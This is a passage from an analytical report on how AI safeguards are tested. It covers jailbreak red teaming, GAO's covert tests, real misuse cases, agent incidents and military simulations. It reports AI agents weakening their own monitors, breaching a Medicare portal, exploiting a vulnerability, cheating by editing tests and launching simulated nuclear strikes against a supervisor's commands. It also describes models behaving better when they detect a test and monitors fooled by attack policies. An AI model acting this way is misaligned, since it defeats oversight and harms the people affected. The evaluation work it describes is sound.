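| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is easy to misread. It compares one test of one system with one test of another, which is weak evidence of a trend. The tests also measured different things. In the earlier, ten-minute test, an expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, while in the later, seven-hour test, an expert had to invent a new attack. If someone had published that attack the following day, the next person might have needed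 only ten minutes again.

The figures show that a determined developer can block the easy attacks. The newer system also complied with slightly fewer harmful requests when attacked, 89% compared with 98% for the older one. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did. It attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. That would also explain why the safeguards against biological misuse, where developers have concentrated, are so much harder to break than those for other subjects.

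In more recent tests involving cyberattacks, finding a jailbreak still took only hours, although the Institute's testers had unusually good access. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours, and that they appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to block those jailbreaks before launch, but the Institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

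*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published the same month by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. It reported no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below about $14,000, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold between the most and least secure models. This is compatible with the Institute's result, because the two tests used different attacks and the Institute's experts could read the safety monitor's reasoning. A buyer should take the FAR.AI result as a sign that GPT-5.6 resists moderately funded outsiders, and the Institute's as a warning about attackers with better access.

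### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester gives a system n requests, drawn at random and independently from some large collection, and it handles all of them properly. The true failure rate p may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

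p ≈ 3/n.

This is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Random trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Supporting a claim that a system fails at most once in 10,000 requests thus takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the earlier trials describe the old system, so strictly the count restarts at zero. Testers also cannot count 30,000 rewordings of the same ten requests as 30,000 trials, because the rewordings are not independent.

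These numbers are large for a military unit. A logistics office that places 200 fuel orders a day needs 150 days to collect 30,000, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Simulated orders are quicker to produce, but the bound then applies only to simulated orders.

Still, the rule is useful for ordinary mistakes and false refusals, provided that the sample resembles the real work. It doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers don't choose requests at random. If one phrasing in ten million gets past the safeguards, a random test of 30,000 phrasings has about a 0.3% chance of including it, and will almost certainly put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000. That rate would be correct for random requests, but an attacker who discovers the phrasing can reuse it with a success rate close to 100%.

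Cisco's results show this gap on a small scale. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 11.16% of attacks that continued over several messages. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 2.74% and 24.68%. Running more single-message tests would not have predicted the higher rates. But three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single-message ones.

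The same arithmetic applies to hours of searching instead of requests. Fable's public bounty ran for an estimated 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. If searchers like those entrants find one at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 3 per 1,000 hours, so they would need at least about 330 hours on average. The AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable in a short test, so its experts may well be faster. An adaptive test that finds no jailbreak therefore supports an estimate of the effort an attack takes, but only for attackers whose skill, tools and access are no better than the testers'.

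### The dispute over its value

Few people deny that red teaming finds faults. Without it, the next person to discover the GPT-5.6 jailbreak whose success rate fell from 10% to zero could have used it. People disagree about how much confidence a buyer should have once the known faults are fixed.

Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*, which presents opposing opinions, includes the sceptical view that classifiers only delay the problem and that no red teaming programme has reliably predicted real attacks. The second claim is difficult to check because successful attackers seldom publish their results and developers can count only the misuse they detect. The same difficulty weakens the case for using red teaming to certify a model, since certification should rest on a demonstrated link between test results and failures in service.

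Critics also worry that developers will learn to pass the tests. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol safely handled 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks in OpenAI's fixed collection of jailbreaks, and Astra handled 97.3%. Part of that gap is an artefact, because OpenAI built the collection from attacks designed to defeat earlier models and trains newer ones to resist automated attackers. The AI Security Institute raised a related problem in a case study published in November 2026. It showed that the choice of attack policy, which governs how a simulated attacker behaves, can make tests of monitors misleading, so a developer could pass honestly and still have a poor monitor.

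Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. When OpenAI simulated Astra's use on internal programming tasks, the model's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. This problem affects tests of the model's own conduct more than tests of separate classifiers, which score the text they receive.

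Testing with attackers kept out of training is a good answer to the charge that developers train for the test. OpenAI generated half the prompts in its fixed collection with an attacker it had not used to produce training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers quite different from those in training. So at least some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, though not to all of them, as OpenAI's own searches showed.

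The defenders mostly concede the point about certification. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them hard to find. The AI Security Institute argues that delay is valuable in itself, because each month in which only the best-defended systems have a dangerous ability gives governments and companies time to prepare before cheaper, less protected models gain it too.

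This reply is convincing for a public service facing criminals. An attack there usually needs many successful steps, and each one gives the developer another chance to notice and close the account. Most attackers will also move on to an easier target. The reply is much less convincing for a model that helps select military targets, where one wrong answer may kill people before anyone reads the log. A hostile intelligence service can also spend far more than $14,000 and has no reason to report what it finds.

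## Covert tests and incidents in deployed systems

Developers usually know when a red-teaming exercise is under way, and they often choose the testers, the subjects and the grading. Covert testers pose as ordinary customers, so developers control none of these choices. GAO, the congressional watchdog, ran covert tests in spring 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released to the public on November 18, describes how investigators obtained feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

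### Four covert attempts

Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. After talking to experts, the agency chose two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two of the four platforms to each scenario and identified them only by letter in the published results, so readers cannot tell which product gave which plan.

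*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the full report, describes the procedure. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with existing prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academics, none of which worked on any platform. They then adapted their requests to each system's replies. They had agreed to end a test as soon as the platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Every platform gave such information in under 12 working hours. All four would have passed a test that used only the existing prompts, so the gap between fixed and adaptive tests also appears outside the laboratory.

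GAO did not publish its prompts, and it describes its methods of getting past the safeguards as common. The prompts triggered some safeguard on every platform, such as refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not determine whether this was a safeguard or an error.

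The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), an automated comparison of press coverage, found that news outlets disagreed about whether to say the safeguards had "failed". GAO wrote in its report that the safeguards activated but investigators got around them. Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's technology audits, said they didn't work. Both descriptions are accurate. The safeguards detected some of the danger and probably slowed the investigators, but the investigators still got what they wanted within two working days.

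To check the plans, the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They also visited suggested locations and confirmed that they could find suggested materials. They built nothing, and for reasons of safety and time they did not verify every step. GAO called information viable if someone could probably use it to plan and carry out an attack. This is a lower standard than success, because an attack can be carried out and still fail.

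The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one plan misplaced roads and another overlooked an obstacle at the site. Errors like these offer little protection, because anyone who visited the site would notice them. An amateur would have more trouble finding an error in the technical instructions, but the experts GAO consulted judged that the suggested explosives would detonate, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

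The companies did not deny that such a result was possible. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said that it could not verify GAO's findings and disputed the comparison between models. Google said that the investigators had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it works on safety with each release. All four said that their products had improved since the test. This may well be true, since Claude Fable 5, with its wide safety margins and its switches to a weaker model, came out only in June. But Brinsa is right that such assurances cannot replace a repeat of the test.

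The investigators' task may have been easier because their scenarios, a conventional bomb and an attack on the grid, fall outside the filters that Anthropic has described in most detail, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The AI Security Institute found jailbreaks much faster for other subjects than for biological misuse. GAO's result is therefore weak evidence about the subjects that developers guard most heavily.

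### Good answers that add up to a bad result

According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses in the conversations and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. Another count came up in GAO's discussions with one of the companies, which Walsh did not name. Of more than 300 prompts, a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh told FedScoop that this was almost "showing off their safeguards", but the investigators had the information they wanted.

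Guardrails can succeed on over 99% of answers and still fail completely on the task as a whole. Three bad answers may be enough if they contain the parts that an attacker could not work out alone. The other 322 answers may also have helped, since Glukhov and colleagues showed that a user can assemble a forbidden text from permitted pieces. OpenAI may also have graded its own product leniently. Publishing the conversations would show which of these explanations are correct, but it would also reveal the plans.

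Judging whole conversations instead of single exchanges would help, but a novelist, a security consultant and a terrorist may ask very similar series of questions. Walsh thinks current technology cannot determine the motive behind a question.

### How much one success proves

GAO tested each platform once. Suppose that a platform gives way to a share q of all attempts like GAO's, where an attempt means a whole investigation of up to 24 working hours. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is then q. If q were below 5%, a success would have been a surprise of less than one in twenty, so a single success gives a 95% lower bound of

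q ≥ 5%.

That is a weak result for any one product. If all four platforms had the same q, the chance of four successes in four attempts would be q⁴, and setting this to 5% gives

q = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 47%.

The platforms may not be equally vulnerable, but four out of four is hard to explain as luck. The 100% figure describes only four attempts by a team with time, persistence and expert advice on the subject, so it can't be used to estimate the share of harmful requests that get through or the share of malicious users who would succeed.

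The products also can't be ranked from these tests, because no platform was tested in both scenarios. If one plan was better than another, the reason could be the platform, the subject or the investigator's luck. GAO also withheld the platforms' names, so readers could not compare them anyway.

How serious the result is depends partly on what the plans added to information that was already available. GAO states that the information was not new, and that the platforms assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. This could matter a great deal, since some people who would give up on weeks of searching might finish if it took only hours. But GAO's four tests did not include a group that used only a search engine, so the time saved is an expert's estimate, and it is unclear how many more people could carry out an attack because of it.

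### Ten chatbots and eighteen scenarios

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN ran a broader test that named the products. They put 18 scenarios to ten popular chatbots. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the researchers modelled the scenarios on real kinds of attack in the United States and Europe, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings. They posed as users interested in violence and included clues to their motives in the prompts.

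Eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses, including Perplexity in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. The other two, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused more than half the time. Only Claude consistently discouraged the user, in 76% of its responses. Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases. One reply from Microsoft's Copilot noted a need for care but then gave detailed advice about rifles.

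The differences between the extremes are too large to be chance. Responses to the same scenario are not independent, so the effective sample size for each chatbot is closer to 18 than to the number of responses. With 18 independent trials, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way. The gap between Perplexity and Claude is well above that, but the gap between Perplexity and Meta AI is too small to be meaningful.

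Some products refused far more often than others, even though all ten companies had access to much the same published research on refusals. This suggests that developers' choices affect the outcome. CCDH's standard was that chatbots should refuse such requests immediately and completely. But the products that refused most are not necessarily the best overall, because a test made up of violent users cannot measure how often a chatbot refuses a hunter, a crime writer or a police trainer.

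The numbers from the two investigations measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict over Claude, which was among the two most resistant products in one and gave way in the other.

| | GAO | CCDH and CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Spring 2026 | November–December 2025 |
| Products | 4, with results anonymous | 10, with results by name |
| Scenarios | 2, with one per product | 18 |
| What counts as one trial | A whole investigation of up to 24 working hours | A single response |
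| What counts as a failure | Enough information for a viable plan | Any response that assisted the would-be attacker |
| Result | 4 of 4 investigations succeeded | More than half of responses for eight products, less than half for two |

The safer of two chatbots when judged by single responses can be the less safe one when judged by what an investigator can extract over many requests. Suppose that chatbot A refuses 95% of dangerous requests, but its other answers contain exactly the details an attacker needs. Chatbot B always gives some help, but only what any gun shop would tell a customer. If any help counts as a failure, A fails on 5% of single responses and B on all of them. But an investigator who can make 100 independent requests has a 99.4% chance of getting a crucial detail from A, and will never get one from B.

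So rates from the two designs can't be compared, and subtracting or averaging them would produce a meaningless number. The CCDH figures are useful for choosing a product for the general public, where most dangerous users are impulsive and may stop at the first refusal. An agency that expects patient opponents would learn more from GAO's design, if the test were repeated often enough to give a rate.

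### Misuse by real attackers

All tests use simulated attackers, whose aims differ from those of real attackers and who may be more or less skilful. The public learns about real attackers mostly from developers, the police and the courts.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case, in which a group of hackers used the company's programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions, and that the hackers broke into a small number of their targets.

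Refusal training did not stop Claude from doing the work. Monitoring was more successful. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations, but some of the break-ins had already happened. Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic did not publish technical traces that would let outsiders check its account or its attribution to China, though it had little to gain from inventing a failure of its own product.

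Other cases involve individuals with few resources. According to Security Management, the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about avoiding the police. A 16-year-old in Finland spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports two more cases, a shooting in Florida and a failed attempt by users in Yemen to build missiles with the help of Anthropic's model.

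These cases show that attackers use chatbots, but not that the attacks depended on them. People carried out bombings and stabbings long before chatbots existed. It is also not always clear that a guardrail failed, because the rules may have allowed some of the questions. To establish either point, an investigator would need the full conversation and some idea of what the attacker would have done without the chatbot.

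Before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI banned the attacker's account for breaking its rules. It did not tell the police because it decided that the conversations did not show credible and imminent planning. The attacker opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. The family of a badly wounded child is suing OpenAI, alleging that the company knew of long-range planning for an attack and did nothing. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

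Whatever the court decides, OpenAI detected a dangerous user and then failed to keep that user out. Deciding whether to tell the police required a threshold, as with a classifier. With a lower threshold, OpenAI would have reported this user, along with an unknown number of people who were angry, ill or writing fiction.

### Failures without an attacker

An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, can also do damage that nobody intended. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* describes two incidents in 2026, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, in which nobody had directed an attack. In OpenAI's case, the models found and exploited a vulnerability on their own.

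The case with the widest political effect happened in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

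When there is no malicious request to filter, safety depends more on tool limits, monitoring and the security of the systems the agent acts on. Monitoring can fail together with the agent. In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them.

Controlled tests can measure how often agents misbehave, which published cases do not show. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. An agent cheats when it gets credit for a task by breaking the rules, for instance by editing the tests its program is supposed to pass. The last column below adds the chance that an agent cheats at least once in ten runs, if runs are independent.

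| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of at least one in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | almost 100% |

These failures can happen without a jailbreak or a hostile user. The fuel-ordering assistant might similarly report that it had compared three suppliers when it had contacted only one, and the officer would approve the order relying on that false report.

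The best and worst models differ almost eightyfold. Google made both the worst and the third-best, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. A customer who switches versions, perhaps to save money, may end up with a much less honest assistant.

An average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences between them. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often and all of Astra's cheating happened in one of them, the rate in that scenario would be 20%, and a customer with similar work would see far more cheating than the 0.8% average suggests. If the scenarios offer unusually tempting shortcuts, everyday work will produce less cheating than the test did. Some models can also recognise a test, so a low score may partly reflect good behaviour under observation.

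### Counting incidents

One well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen, and sometimes shows which safeguard gave way. For a safeguard that was supposed to make something impossible, one case is enough to refute the claim. Estimating how often it happens is much harder. The number of published cases, R, depends on four quantities:

R = N × p × d × r

N is the number of times people or agents could have caused a failure, p is the share of those times they did, d is the share of failures that someone detects, and r is the share of detected failures that someone makes public. Outsiders usually know only R, and two hypothetical services show how little they can infer from it.

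| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs (N) | 1 million | 100 million |
| Failures (N × p) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share detected and published (d × r) | 20% | 2% |
| Published cases (R) | 20 | 20 |
| Failure rate (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Both services publish 20 cases. B has caused ten times as many failures as A, but each of its runs is one-tenth as likely to fail. OpenAI's 19 published cases alone don't show which service its record resembles. Comparing companies by their published cases would also penalize the company that searches hardest for failures and discloses them most openly.

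A rising count is just as ambiguous. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) mentions that OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. If the next figure is 400, that might mean more dangerous users, more users overall, better detection or a lower threshold for referral. OpenAI promised the Canadian government after Tumbler Ridge that it would strengthen its detection, so some increase would be a sign that it had kept that promise.

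Public cases are also a biased sample, because developers can report only the attackers they detect, which leaves out those who succeeded unnoticed. The Yemeni missile project is known partly because Anthropic could observe it. Collections of misuse cases therefore probably make attackers look less skilled, and monitoring more effective, than they are.

Developers could supply much of the missing information. They know roughly how many conversations and agent runs they host, which gives N. To estimate d, they can plant known test cases in live traffic and count how many their monitoring finds. If it finds 160 of 200, d is about 80%, and 40 genuine cases found in the same period would suggest that about 50 occurred. This works only if the planted cases are as hard to detect as the genuine ones, and clever attackers will be harder to detect. Outsiders can do something similar with a covert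 test such as GAO's. In GAO's very small sample, one of four companies clearly suspended the account, and it did so after the investigators had finished.

Military use makes all of these quantities harder to obtain. Where the developer cannot read the logs, only the customer or its hosts can count runs, plant test cases and notice failures, and they may classify what they find. An error can also be hard to attribute, as in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, because an AI system's output is mixed with old intelligence and human decisions. Researchers outside the armed forces have therefore relied mainly on simulated military tasks, where they can count every attempt.

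## Experiments on military and intelligence tasks

A simulation can show how often a model refuses, contradicts itself or recommends an attack. Whether the result is tolerable depends on the harm each mistake causes, which is different in military work. For example, a refusal to answer a question about explosives usually just annoys a member of the public, but a bomb-disposal technician beside a live device may die without the answer.

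### A threshold when both errors can kill

The blocking rule used earlier for a single filter comes from comparing two expected costs. If a request has a probability p of being harmful, blocking it costs (1 − p)C_refusal on average and allowing it costs pC_miss, where C_refusal and C_miss are the costs of a wrongful refusal and of a miss. Blocking is the better choice when pC_miss > (1 − p)C_refusal, which rearranges to

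p > C_refusal / (C_refusal + C_miss).

In military use, the values of the two costs can change this threshold substantially. The ratios in this table are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Invented case | Cost of a miss compared with a wrongful refusal | Block when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous member of the public asks about explosives | 100 times as high | about 1% |
| Planner asks about an enemy's chemical weapons | Equal | 50% |
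| Medic under fire asks for the highest safe dose of a sedative | One tenth as high | about 91% |

A filter with one threshold for all three users would be badly wrong for at least two of them.

The software can also pass a doubtful request to a person. If a check carries a loss of K and the reviewer always decides correctly, review has the lowest expected loss when K is below both pC_miss and (1 − p)C_refusal. If each error carries a loss of 100 units and a check carries a loss of 5, review is the best option for every request with p between 5% and 95%. If delay during a firefight raises the loss from a check to 50 units, review is never the best option.

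All of this concerns harmful requests, but a commander can also ask a proper question and get disastrous advice. The rule still works if p is the probability that the answer is wrong, but content filters do not estimate that probability.

### Refusals of legitimate questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse soldiers' questions. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model would probably refuse. The researchers put the questions to 31 general-purpose models and three military ones. Software searched the replies for phrases typical of a refusal, and another model then sorted the flagged replies into refusals, evasions and admissions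 of ignorance.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |

The company had already trained its own model, EdgeRunner 20B, for military tasks. The model refused almost exactly as often as the OpenAI model it was based on (97.0%), so training a model on military subjects doesn't necessarily reduce its refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues think the blank replies came from filters outside the model, which a military customer could remove fairly easily.

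The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so Nova's 98.2% refusal rate doesn't measure how often it would refuse a soldier's ordinary requests. The test also contains no requests that a model should refuse, so a model that helped anyone with anything would get a perfect score.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on military rules and doctrine and found few refusals. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of the questions. GPT-5 Mini, which refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions, averaged 94.3% correct answers on this test. Refusal rates evidently depend on the questions as much as on the model, so a unit that wants to know how often a model will refuse its requests has to test a sample of them.

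A low average refusal rate can hide a serious problem, because the refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concern high-consequence matters, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Wrong answers were much more common than refusals. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused 1.7% of the questions and averaged 82.4% correct, so roughly nine in ten of its failures were wrong answers. A content filter would let those through, because an incorrect account of the rules of engagement contains nothing forbidden.

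### Advice to escalate

Crisis simulations test for a more dangerous kind of bad advice, which is to escalate a conflict. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models govern eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base, the only model without further training on human ratings, escalated most. That training may therefore reduce escalation, but it did not prevent it.

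In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

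| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, but that figure includes alerts and posturing, so it is not a rate of nuclear use. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an action that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

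The percentages appear to be based on 14 sides per model, one in each of twelve games against rivals and both in a game against itself. If so, Claude and GPT-5.2 differ on tactical nuclear use by only three sides, which could easily be chance.

The evidence for an effect of deadlines is stronger. GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17% of cases without a deadline (about one side in six) and in every case with one (eight of eight). If deadlines made no difference and the sides were independent, a split this extreme would occur about three times in 1,000. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. Even so, a tester who had run only the games without deadlines would have judged GPT-5.2 to be restrained.

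Models appear less aggressive when tested on single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) turned 151 expert-written scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and the wording. Eight models answered each prompt five times, choosing from a fixed list of actions. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

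Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Some of the difference arises because Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. A 2% chance per turn compounds to about 28% over 16 turns (1 − 0.98¹⁶), still far below 64%. The rest probably comes from the game itself, which has an opponent who retaliates, territory to lose and a winner at the end. A model that gives moderate advice when asked once may therefore give much more violent advice late in a crisis.

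Neither study tested people on the same scenarios, so we can't tell whether officers would have done better. The nearest comparison is a 2024 wargame about the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, it showed that models can be more aggressive than national-security experts.

### Whether a guardrail would have stopped it

In these experiments, the researchers included violent actions among the options and asked the model to choose, so a content filter would have had no rule to enforce. A filter that blocked every recommendation involving nuclear weapons would be useless to a nuclear planner and would still allow recommendations for reckless conventional attacks.

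Refusal training sometimes leads models to refuse such questions, but this depends mainly on how the question is asked. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models refused to say whether to launch a nuclear attack when asked directly. All nine models tested made that decision when it was presented as a move in a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In one version, the model's side was already certain to win, so it had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of 30 runs in English, but in none of 30 runs in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

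Touchent then added an instruction to do all reasoning in English, and Claude's launch rate in English rose from 40% to 93%. The instruction doesn't mention weapons, and an administrator might well add a similar one to make a model's reasoning easier to review. The rates are poor forecasts because the prompt required victory and didn't mention civilians.

Instructions can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking it to consider de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and cut nuclear actions from 0.08 per nation in each game to none. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

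That conclusion goes too far. The experiment tested one model in one scenario and did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that surrendered at once would have scored very well. An instruction also offers no protection if the model disregards it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models that found simulated nuclear strikes launched in violation of a supervisor's commands. Limiting the tools available to the models would have stopped those strikes, but it would not stop a person from accepting a model's bad advice.

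### Different answers to the same crisis

A model's advice can also vary when the crisis stays the same. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an officer who asked only once would not discover.

Answers also varied with the country the model advised. Averaged across models, nuclear threats or use made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

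Fixed lists of answers might exaggerate or hide inconsistency. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, avoided them by asking five models to write their own recommendations to a president in a crisis modelled on Taiwan. They collected 20 answers in each simulation and compared all 190 pairs. The inconsistency score is the average of

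1 − B(aᵢ, aⱼ),

where B measures how similar two answers are in meaning, from about 0 to 1. In a check of the method, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, while changing the meaning but keeping similar wording produced 0.37. Shrivastava and colleagues treated 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning. All five models gave answers that differed in substance.

They also set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from the models' answers, and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than randomness did. This weakens the case for low temperature as a safeguard, because two officers who describe the same crisis in different words may still get different plans.

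A better safeguard would be to ask the model several times, vary the wording and alert the user when the answers conflict. In the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues, 78% of the answers in which DeepSeek chose nuclear use came from prompts on which its five runs disagreed, so asking five times would have exposed most of them. The method would work less well for Gemini, which was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

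### Red teaming for military medicine

Wrong advice from a language model can also kill in military medicine. In January 2025, the Pentagon announced the results of a red-teaming exercise on two possible medical uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise with more than 200 participants, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025). OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reports that participants compared three popular models and recorded over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

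That is about four findings per participant, but it isn't a failure rate, because the announcement does not give the number of attempts. The announcement also describes the findings only as "potential", so the total may combine trivial faults with fatal ones.

The exercise does show the value of testers who know the work. If a summary leaves out a soldier's penicillin allergy, no safety classifier would flag it, because the remaining text is accurate and harmless. A nurse who has read the full notes would notice the omission at once. Software could catch some omissions by comparing the allergies in the record with those in the summary, but someone has to write a separate check for each kind of error.

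### Intelligence reports and ICD 203

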